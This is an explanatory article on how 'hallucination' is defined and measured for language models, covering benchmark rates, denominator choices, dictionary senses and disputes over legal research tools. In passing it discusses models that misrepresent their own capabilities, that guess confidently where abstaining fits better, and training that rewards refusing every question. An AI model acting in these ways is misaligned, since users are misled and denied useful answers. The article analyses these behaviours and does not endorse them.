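Most early definitions of hallucination in text generation compared the output with its input. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects examples. In one from 2019, hallucination is information "not grounded in the input", and in several from 2020 it is fluent text that is unfaithful to its source. But a definition from 2017 already required the content to be both incorrect and unsupported, so researchers didn't switch from faithfulness to correctness in a single step.

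In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the best-known definition of hallucination, which is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call this the most inclusive and standard definition. They justify the word by comparing such text to a psychological hallucination, which feels real. The text reads fluently and seems to rest on a real context, so people find it hard to spot.

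A chatbot often answers without being given a source document. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the chatbot names Haruki Murakami instead of the winner, Jon Fosse. This answer doesn't contradict anything in the user's question, so it isn't a hallucination if the word requires being unfaithful to a source document. To call such answers hallucinations, researchers had to compare them with something other than a source document.

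Researchers extended the term in two ways. Some kept the old definition but broadened the meaning of "source". According to Liu and colleagues, Ji's team and many later researchers extend it in practice to databases and general knowledge of the world. Others added new categories. One 2023 survey divided hallucinations into those that conflict with the user's input, with earlier parts of the conversation, or with facts. Another, by Huang and colleagues, divided them into failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality.

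Chatbot makers were using "hallucination" to mean factual errors by then. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it described as confident statements that weren't true. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues connect the word's wide adoption, in the sense of inaccuracies and factual mistakes, with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

Whether this counts as broadening depends on the new definition. Definitions that accept either standard, such as Huang and colleagues' two categories, are broader because they keep the old failures of faithfulness and add wrong answers to questions. A definition like Meta's also adds wrong answers, but it excludes true statements that the old sense covered, such as the remark about Vietnam. A summarizer that adds only true facts could have a high rate of hallucination by the old sense and a rate of zero by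 Meta's.

### Actions as hallucinations

Researchers have also extended the term to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by clicking on web pages, running commands or using other software. According to Liu and colleagues, MIRAGE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, treats an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful or inappropriate given the agent's instructions, its earlier actions or what it has observed.

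Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket for less than 50 euros. If the agent tries to click on a student discount that isn't on the page, it is acting on something absent, much like a captioning program that mentions a laptop not in the image. If it goes to the payment page as though it had chosen a seat when it hasn't, the action conflicts with its history. If it buys a ticket for 80 euros, the action conflicts with the user's instructions.

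The 80-euro ticket is the doubtful case because the agent may have misread the price, or may have read both numbers correctly and bought the ticket anyway. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for output that implies something false about the world, and to treat bad choices based on a correct understanding as a separate kind of error. Under their definition, only misreading the price would count as hallucination, while a definition that includes all inappropriate actions could cover both cases.

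An agent's actions can also change the reference standard during a task. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, whether an agent can see an object depends on whether it has picked up a lamp. "I can see the key" may be false at the third step and true at the tenth, so a checker can't judge whether the sentence is true without knowing what the agent has done so far.

### Five starting points

Histories of the term "hallucination" start in 1982, 1985, 2000, 2015 or 2018, and several writers start with work in their own field. Liu and colleagues, who study language models, trace the "original notion" to the 2018 research on translation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) cites the same research and a 2017 paper by Wiseman and colleagues, also on text generation. Chen and colleagues, who cover images as well as text, start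 with Baker and Kanade in 2000.

The habit isn't universal. Ji and colleagues and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues work on language, but both begin the word's history with Baker and Kanade. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues then name Karpathy as the first to use the word in the deep learning era. The Prospect magazine article *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* starts with 1970s models of biological neurons, where the word was connected with altered perception and dreaming, then moves to Mjolsness in the 1980s.

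Some of these accounts are compatible, since the 2018 research can be the origin of a definition that translation researchers still use without being the first use of the word. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues are mistaken when they call Baker and Kanade's paper the earliest documented use. The word appears 18 years earlier in Tait's 1982 thesis, and Mjolsness also used it before Baker and Kanade within image processing. Deng and Byrne used it in 2008 for a failure in an older form of machine translation, long before the research that Liu and colleagues treat as the beginning.

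Tait used the word before Google existed, to complain about a program that gave no sign that it had misunderstood. Histories that start later make it easy to suspect that AI companies coined a flattering name for their products' mistakes. Pearson discusses one such account, by the linguist Ben Zimmer, which begins with Karpathy in 2015 and continues with researchers at Google in 2018.

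## Why two hallucination rates for one model can disagree

To calculate a hallucination rate, an evaluator has to decide which outputs count as hallucinations and what to divide their number by. The choice between faithfulness and factuality affects the numerator. The denominator matters just as much, mainly because models sometimes abstain, so two evaluators who mark every answer identically can still publish very different rates for the same model.

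### One hundred questions

Suppose two models, X and Z, face the same 100 factual questions. X gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and says that it doesn't know the other 20. Z gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2. Call a question a miss if the model doesn't get it right, either because it answers wrongly or because it abstains. X then has 40 misses and Z has 10. An evaluator can divide the wrong answers by the number of questions, attempts or misses:

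| Wrong answers | Model X | Model Z |
|---|---|---|
| per question | 20/100 = 20% | 8/100 = 8% |
| per attempt | 20/80 = 25% | 8/98 = 8.2% |
| per miss | 20/40 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |

Z has a much lower hallucination rate than X per question and per attempt, but a much higher one per miss. Someone who asks both models all 100 questions will get 20 false answers from X and 8 from Z. The rate per miss measures how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer, which is half the time for X and four times out of five for Z.

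The rate per miss can get worse when a model improves. Suppose an update lets X correctly answer the 20 questions it used to decline, so it now gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The number of wrong answers hasn't changed, and the rate per attempt falls from 25% to 20%. But the rate per miss rises from 50% to 100%, because every remaining miss is a wrong answer. A model that declines all 100 questions has a rate per miss of 0%.

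Liu and colleagues ask what a developer has measured if a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Suppose model X's wrong answers fall from 20 to 12, which is a 40% reduction per question. If X now abstains on the other eight, the rate per miss (the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and abstentions) also falls by 40%, from 50% to 30%. If X gets those eight right, the rate per miss falls by only 25%, to 37.5%. The rate per miss therefore improves more when X replaces wrong answers with abstentions than with correct answers.

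### A test that counts guesses

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rate per miss. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and whether they abstain when they can't. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, gives the formula:

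hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The company also reports accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions a model gets right, and a net score, which is that percentage minus the percentage it gets wrong. X would have an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Z would have better accuracy (90%) and a better net score (82) but a worse hallucination rate (80%).

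Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate among current models at 4%, followed by its Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In an October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon, the company reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% in November, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same benchmark.

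A reader could easily take 59% to mean that most of Astra's answers are false. The published figures make it possible to work out, for some models, how many answers really are. If a is the accuracy, h the hallucination rate and N the net score, all written as fractions, then N = a − h(1 − a), which gives a = (N + h)/(1 + h). Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, so its accuracy is (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, and the hallucination rate follows from those. Rounded, the results are:

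| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

These three models rank in the same order whether the evaluator divides by questions or by misses, so the reversal between X and Z doesn't occur here. But the rates themselves differ greatly. Fable 5.1 answers about one question in five incorrectly, while its hallucination rate, which divides by misses, is above two thirds.

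Even specialist writers can get the formula wrong. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The figures are consistent if the rate is incorrect answers divided by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Those made up 46% of the total, and 88% of 46% is about 40%, so the model answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Subtracting that from 54% gives roughly the net score of 13 that the newsletter reports.

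Artificial Analysis doesn't always use "hallucinate" in line with its own formula either. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than provide a correct answer" to a difficult question. Here "hallucinate" means answering wrongly, since the comparison is between wrong and right answers, as in the net score, and leaves out abstentions.

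### Questions, claims and summaries

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* treats the share of all questions that a model answers wrong as its hallucination rate. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Their hallucination rates are therefore 75% and 26%. Artificial Analysis' formula would make them 99% and 33%. The newer model does far better by either measure, but a leaderboard that ranked the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

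For a model that abstains very often, dividing wrong answers by attempts gives the highest hallucination rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. The summary reports a test of factual knowledge in several languages, in which the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and responded "Unsure" to 55.2%. If it answered the remaining 32.7% correctly, its hallucination rate is 12% of all questions, 18% of those it didn't answer correctly, and 27% of those it attempted.

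Longer answers contain many claims, so the evaluator also has to choose whether to count incorrect claims or responses that contain them. A chart in the 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives both rates for answers to real ChatGPT users, with web browsing turned on. OpenAI found that 12.7% of the claims made by its o3 model were incorrect, and that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. So o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but slightly worse by response.

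The two rates also differ in how serious an error has to be to count. The average o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims, which implies about 1.1 incorrect ones. If those errors had been distributed randomly among the claims, roughly 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The reported share is 22%, partly because the per-response rate excludes minor errors. Errors may also be concentrated in a few responses.

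Summarization leaderboards also change the reference standard. The best known is Vectara's, which uses the company's own model to check summaries for information that isn't in the source text. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* lists 2025 rates of about 1.4% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A summarizer has the source in front of it, so a low rate is weak evidence of how often the same model will invent a fact from memory. The leaderboard also tests only faithfulness to the source, so it can count a true remark like the one about Vietnam as a hallucination.

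Artificial Analysis uses both standards. AA-Omniscience compares answers with facts about the world. The company's version of a legal work benchmark checks each document a model produces against the source documents for the task. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### One model at 4% and at 51%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on September 3, 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", where lower is better. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model.

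The denominator can explain some of the difference. If Astra got 60% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, it missed 40%, and 51% of those is about 20% of all questions. Dividing by all questions would lower the rate to 4.2% only if Astra got about 92% right. The best accuracy on the current version of AA-Omniscience, from which the company has removed easy questions, is 68%. So the two tests very likely also differ in their questions or in what counts as a hallucination.

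OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what its hallucination benchmark measures. The benchmark may count false claims about what the model can do, such as saying that it has opened a file when it has no access to files. The announcement lists the result under alignment, next to tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, and not with the academic or scientific results. It also says that Astra is "three times less likely" than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misrepresent its own capabilities, and Sol's 12.2% on the benchmark is 2.9 times Astra's 4.2%. If the benchmark does count such claims, Astra's two hallucination rates have almost no subject matter in common. But this is a guess based on where the result is listed and the ratio between the two models' scores.

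The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. The evaluators count how many of the new model's responses contain any error, and how many repeat the flagged error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination. It warns that the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use, but a result as low as 4.2% fits poorly with that warning.

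The 4.2% figure also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Noise of that size is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark and leaves out even the number of test items.

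Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap between 4.2% and 51% comes from the questions, the marking or the denominator. Astra improved on Sol in both tests, with a rate about two thirds lower on OpenAI's benchmark and 45% lower on AA-Omniscience, where Sol had scored 92%. The rise from 51% to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the newer model is worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions between the two measurements.

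### What researchers mean by the word

The best evidence on how researchers define hallucination is the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. They searched the main online archive of language-processing papers for work published up to April 19, 2024, found 164, and kept the 103 that dealt with hallucination in some depth.

Only 44 of the 103 papers defined hallucination, but 87 measured it, so at least 43 measured it without defining it. Some of them may have relied on their metric to make the meaning clear, but the metrics varied too. The audit counted 25 statistical metrics, most of them designed to score how far a text departs from a reference, and 18 datasets or models built to measure hallucination. About 10% of the papers that measured hallucination relied only on human judges, and 28% combined human judges with statistics.

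The researchers broke the definitions down into eight attributes, such as being fluent, confident, unfaithful to the input or inconsistent with facts. They found 31 different combinations, which they call frameworks. That number probably overstates the disagreement. For example, "fluent text unfaithful to the input" and "text unfaithful to the input" count as different frameworks, but someone applying them would label nearly every output the same way. The differences between tasks are more informative. Papers on translation mostly defined hallucination as output that can't be verified from the source, while papers on conversational systems also included conflicts with real-world facts.

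The same team surveyed people who work in language processing and AI, contacting them by email and on social media. Some of the contacts came from 15 randomly chosen American universities. Of 223 responses, 171 were usable, and about three quarters of those came from academics. The team asked respondents to define hallucination in their own words and found 12 frameworks in the answers. Most definitions involved factuality or faithfulness to the input. One academic described a believable response "not based on actual fact", without mentioning a source document.

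More than 92% of respondents saw hallucination as a weakness, although about 12% connected it with creativity. Slightly over half preferred the word "hallucination" or had no alternative to offer. Among the rest, about 40% chose "fabrication", the most popular replacement. Some preferred "confabulation", and one explained that "fabrication" suggests an intention to deceive.

In the survey, 47% of respondents also said they encountered hallucinated content occasionally, and 29% said frequently. For this question, the team defined it as "factually incorrect or unrelated to the input". This definition covers both main senses of the term, so we can't tell from the answers which kind of error respondents encountered.

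### A definition with choices left open

Liu and colleagues want to end this confusion with a single definition, in which the evaluator has to fill in four things:

- The reference world, W, settles what is true for the purposes of the test. It may be a document, a database, a game or the real world.
- The view, V, is the part of that world the model can see.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins if two of them disagree.
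- The truth function, T, uses W and P to label each claim as true, false or unknown.

If x is the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in the output, the definition is:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a model that reads the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. They expect a summarization researcher to call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and a researcher on general question answering to disagree because the reply is true.

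Both verdicts follow from the definition, even though the model receives the same passage in both cases. For the summarization researcher, W is the passage, and P gives it priority over outside knowledge, so the claim that Holmes has no real address is false and the model has hallucinated. For the other researcher, W is the real world and P gives real-world facts priority, so the same claim is true.

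The two researchers can now see that they disagree about which source should take priority, so they no longer have to argue about Holmes or the word "hallucination". The definition doesn't specify which source to choose, so they would have to consider what the test is for. A teacher testing reading comprehension wants the address in the passage, while a tourist planning to visit a real detective needs the correction. Liu and colleagues accept that conflict policies may be subjective, and present their framework as a way to diagnose disagreements.

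In another of their examples, the retrieved document takes priority over the user. The user asks for the capital of Freedonia, described as lying on the east coast above New York. The model also receives a document saying that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. It answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The claim about the capital is false, so the output counts as a hallucination, but the claim about the population is labeled "unknown".

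That label is a problem for the claim that the definition covers all earlier ones. If the model had stated only the population, it would have invented a number without hallucinating, since only false claims count. The remark about Vietnam raises the same problem, because it is a hallucination by the older standard of faithfulness. In their summarization example, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article is a complete description of the events. An evaluator who takes "complete" strictly can label everything missing from the article as false, which matches the older standard but requires calling a true statement false. If the evaluator labels the remark "unknown" instead, the new definition doesn't count it as a hallucination and so fails to cover the older sense.

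The definition also applies to one output at a time, so it doesn't determine the denominator of a hallucination rate. X's 20 wrong answers are hallucinations and its 20 abstentions aren't, but its rate can still be 20%, 25% or 50%, depending on the denominator. Because one false claim is enough to make a response a hallucination, a long response with one error counts the same as one with nine. An evaluator who fills in all four choices still has to state the denominator when publishing a percentage.

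The approach works best where the reference world is small and fully known. In chess, a program can store the position and check the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move. If a pawn blocks the capture, evaluators will agree that the claim is false. General knowledge has no such complete record, so Liu and colleagues recommend using a specific, dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Two evaluators using the same snapshot should then get the same labels, even where Wikipedia is mistaken.

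### Guesses and false beliefs

In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) focus more on why models answer when they should abstain. Part of their explanation is a proof that pretraining would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. They compare writing an answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that writes only valid answers has, in effect, solved the judging task for every candidate answer. A model that can't tell the right birthday of a little-known person from a wrong one can't reliably write the right one either. It could avoid the error only by saying "I don't know", and a model that gave that reply to every question would never make such errors.

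Scoring is the other part of the explanation. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing a particular answer correctly. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and abstaining still scores zero, guessing scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right should therefore guess under the first rule and abstain under the second. Artificial Analysis gives a similar reason for its penalty, but adds that attempts that may fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software.

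Rewarding a low rate per miss would go too far in the other direction. If X answers one of its 20 declined questions correctly, its rate rises from 50% (20/40) to 51.3% (20/39). A developer who cared only about that rate would train models to refuse every question they might get wrong, and could have them refuse the rest without raising it. Artificial Analysis uses the net score as its main result, which avoids this problem.

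Liu and colleagues agree that abstention reduces hallucinations, but object that it doesn't correct a model's picture of the world. In their example, an agent fails to register the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent admits that it doesn't know how to continue, it avoids a false statement, but the user's form remains unsent. This is a fair point about usefulness but a weak objection to Kalai and colleagues. They are explaining why models make false statements, and their explanation doesn't require that a model which makes none can do everything.

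The two papers do differ over guesses, however. Kalai and colleagues treat confident guesses as the central case of hallucination, while Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about them. Liu and colleagues treat confident answers from a model that "may know it is uncertain" as a separate problem of incentives, just as they don't count a well-informed agent's bad choices as hallucinations. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output. If a model states that TechCorp was founded in 1987 when the right year is 1991, the definition counts the claim as a hallucination whether the model guessed or had a firm but mistaken record of the year. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture can hallucinate through overconfident statements.

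AA-Omniscience also can't distinguish a guess from a mistake the model learned in training. Artificial Analysis describes a wrong answer as one where the model should have refused or admitted to not knowing, which is a fair description of a guess. But the model might have learned the wrong year, 1987, from dozens of websites that all copied the same mistake. In that case it had no reason to abstain, yet the formula still counts the answer against it.

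Under HalluLens, a set of three benchmarks by Bang and colleagues, repeating the mistaken year is a factual error rather than a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Naming TechCorp's former chief executive is also a factual error if the company replaced him after the developer collected the data. HALoGEN, another benchmark from 2025, records whether a wrong fact was in the training data but, according to Liu and colleagues, counts it as a hallucination either way.

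The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Better or newer data would correct the year and the name, while training a model to abstain would do little about an error that its training data supports. However, an outside evaluator can look up TechCorp's founding year in a public register but usually can't search a commercial model's training data.

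## Hallucination in dictionaries, the press and official guidance

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers had to explain "hallucination" to readers who knew the word from psychiatry or drugs. On January 10, 2023, the New York Times described a chatbot that might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, and said AI researchers "call this generation of untruths 'hallucination'". In May 2023, the Grammarphobia language blog's post *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* quoted this explanation and noted that no standard dictionary had yet recorded the new sense.

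The Times referred to untruths without mentioning a source document. A chatbot can say something untrue about the frog in Twain's story whether or not the user has supplied the text.

### What the dictionaries left out and added

In late 2023, the University of Cambridge (2023) announced that the Cambridge Dictionary had added an AI sense of "hallucinate" and made it the Word of the Year. In the traditional sense, a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, usually because of illness or a drug. In the new sense, an artificial intelligence that hallucinates "produces false information". This definition doesn't mention a source document, which is central to Ji and colleagues' research definition.

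The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a summary contains a hallucination. The remark about Vietnam, which was true but not in the TechCorp article, is a hallucination only under Ji and colleagues' definition, while a mistake copied faithfully from the article is one only under Cambridge's. Cambridge's definition also excludes some failures that translation researchers care about. A translation that repeats one phrase twenty times is useless but may contain no false information.

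Cambridge's definition doesn't mention confidence, but its announcement describes AI tools that hallucinate "in a confident and sometimes believable manner". Dictionary.com, which chose the same word of the year, made confidence part of the definition. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023), the information has to be false, "contrary to the intent of the user", and presented "as if true and factual". If a chatbot says that it isn't sure when TechCorp was founded but would guess 1987, and the right year is 1991, the answer doesn't meet this definition because the chatbot doesn't present its guess as fact. The condition about the user's intent excludes fiction that the user asked for, such as a story about a talking frog.

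The idea of confidence had already appeared in Tait's complaint about FRUMP and Meta's warning about BlenderBot 2, but Ji and colleagues' definition of hallucination doesn't require confidence.

The dictionaries also treated the machine as the one that hallucinates. Ji and colleagues had justified the word by how real the text seems to a reader. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist quoted in Cambridge's announcement, said that the verb implies "an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality", and that this agent is the AI rather than the user. He took this usage as a sign that people readily give AI human attributes, not as a sign that many believe it is sentient.

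Journalists sometimes used the word more loosely than either dictionary. In Prospect in November 2023, a university teacher who had put essay questions to ChatGPT counted among its hallucinations both invented citations and misleading generalisations, which need not be strictly false. Cambridge's announcement also gave examples of two different kinds of error. A law firm that relied on ChatGPT cited court cases that didn't exist, and Google's chatbot Bard got a fact wrong about a real telescope, the James Webb Space Telescope.

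Academic definitions were no more consistent. For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 1, 2023. They found about 3,750 records, of which 333 defined the term as applied to language models, in their own words or by citing another paper. Hardly any definitions came from outside computer science before ChatGPT. Afterwards they came from medicine, law and other fields, and ranged from "nonsensical" text to text that merely departed from established knowledge. Even within translation, one paper defined hallucinated text as fluent but irrelevant, and another as abnormal and unrelated.

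Maleki and colleagues excluded the image-processing sense from their review, so their count understates the variety of meanings. They also used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points of the definitions in each field, which makes those summaries less reliable than the 333 definitions themselves, all of which they printed in an appendix.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

In law, the difference between an invented case and an ordinary mistake became commercially important. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In 2023 both began selling chatbots that they said would avoid the trouble lawyers had had with ChatGPT. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A Thomson Reuters official wrote that the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

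Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model along with the question, so the model can use them instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the companies' claims with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in March 2024, before running them, to show that they hadn't picked the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on a particular place or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question by hand into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison,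 they gave the questions to GPT-4, which had no legal database to search.

They graded the responses by hand, first for correctness and then for whether the cited sources supported the answer. Their own example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court answered in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015):

| Response | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
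| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | correct and grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | correct but misgrounded | hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | correct but ungrounded | incomplete |
| No | incorrect | hallucination |
| Declines to answer | refusal | incomplete |

*Miranda* is about police questioning. The second response is right about the Constitution but falsely implies that *Miranda* supports the answer. The third response cites no source, so Magesh and colleagues treat it as missing something a lawyer needs.

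Magesh and colleagues also set a stricter standard than faithfulness to the retrieved documents. If the search retrieves a case from the wrong state and the model reports it accurately, a summarization researcher would call the answer faithful. Under their standard, the answer is misgrounded because the case doesn't govern the question.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of them. Despite their similar hallucination rates, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only 19% accurately and gave incomplete responses to 62%. Among complete responses, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for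 Lexis+ AI. This gave them more chances to include a false claim, and a single false claim was enough for a response to count as a hallucination.

To check the grading, a fourth person relabelled 48 responses using only the written instructions and agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time. Other people can therefore apply the definition fairly consistently, but LexisNexis had been using a different one.

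When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by another judge. They count this as a hallucination, but grant that the citation is "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense because the case exists.

LexisNexis defended the narrow sense. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, said in LawSites' *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) that the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". He also said that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. According to the statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), "linked" means that a user can open the cited source through a hyperlink. A missing link means that LexisNexis couldn't match the citation to its data.

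On that reading, the company's slogan and the researchers' 17% can both be correct. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations. This is a good objection, because few lawyers would read the slogan that narrowly. The narrow promise still has some value, because it covers invented cases like the ones from ChatGPT that a New York lawyer was sanctioned for citing in 2023.

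The dispute with Thomson Reuters was less about the word "hallucination" and more about the testing. The first version of the study tested only Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for the questions and then provided access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. In reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its internal tests, compared with the 42% that Magesh and colleagues found. It suggested that the researchers had asked types of question its customers rarely or never ask.

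That may explain part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose, and they don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. But the Stanford test counts an answer as accurate only if it also has citations that support it, and Thomson Reuters doesn't explain in its reply whether its own graders required that.

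By August 2024 Dahn, the company's head of Westlaw product management, wanted to drop the word "hallucination". *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) recommends "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead, because people often define a hallucination narrowly as a fabrication, and customers also care about real cases that don't answer the question. Dahn thus accepts the researchers' wider range of failures but disagrees about how serious some of them are. Dahn rates a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as low in harm, since a lawyer will notice it on reading the case. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Which assessment is right depends on how often lawyers read the cases they cite.

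At least one court has kept "hallucinations" for fictitious cases. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered briefs that a lawyer had drafted with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. The briefs cited real authorities but included three quotations that appear in none of them, and they misstated what two earlier cases had decided. The court held that avoiding hallucinations "does not absolve him", even though it cited the study by Magesh and colleagues, whose definition counts these errors as hallucinations. It removed the lawyer from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The outcome didn't depend on the word, because a lawyer's duty to check covers both kinds of error.

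Similarly, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The paper also mentions a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Whether *Farris* belongs on such a list depends on how its compiler defines hallucination.

### Later tests of legal tools

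Later evaluations mostly score accuracy and leave the disputed word "hallucination" out of the results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's and LexisNexis's tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and LexisNexis's got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool often reported a law that a state didn't have, whereas LexisNexis's missed most of the laws that did exist.

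These scores may be somewhat too low. The answer key came from the US Department of Labor, whose lawyers had overlooked some state laws. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only when grading STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, which raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so they had to shorten the background they gave it.

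Vals AI's 2025 comparison, *VLAIR*, used 200 questions and gave separate scores for correctness and for citing suitable sources, which the Stanford test combines. Three specialist legal tools averaged 80% for correctness, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for their sources. All four did better overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI took part, and companies could withdraw before publication, so the results probably favour products whose makers expected to do well.

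Interviews with public defenders in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) suggest that misgrounded citations are still a problem. One defender said they asked Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity and got a reasonable-sounding answer citing a case that didn't support it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing for hallucination mainly by checking whether the authority cited for each important claim supports it and applies in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

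### Bullshit, hype and confabulation

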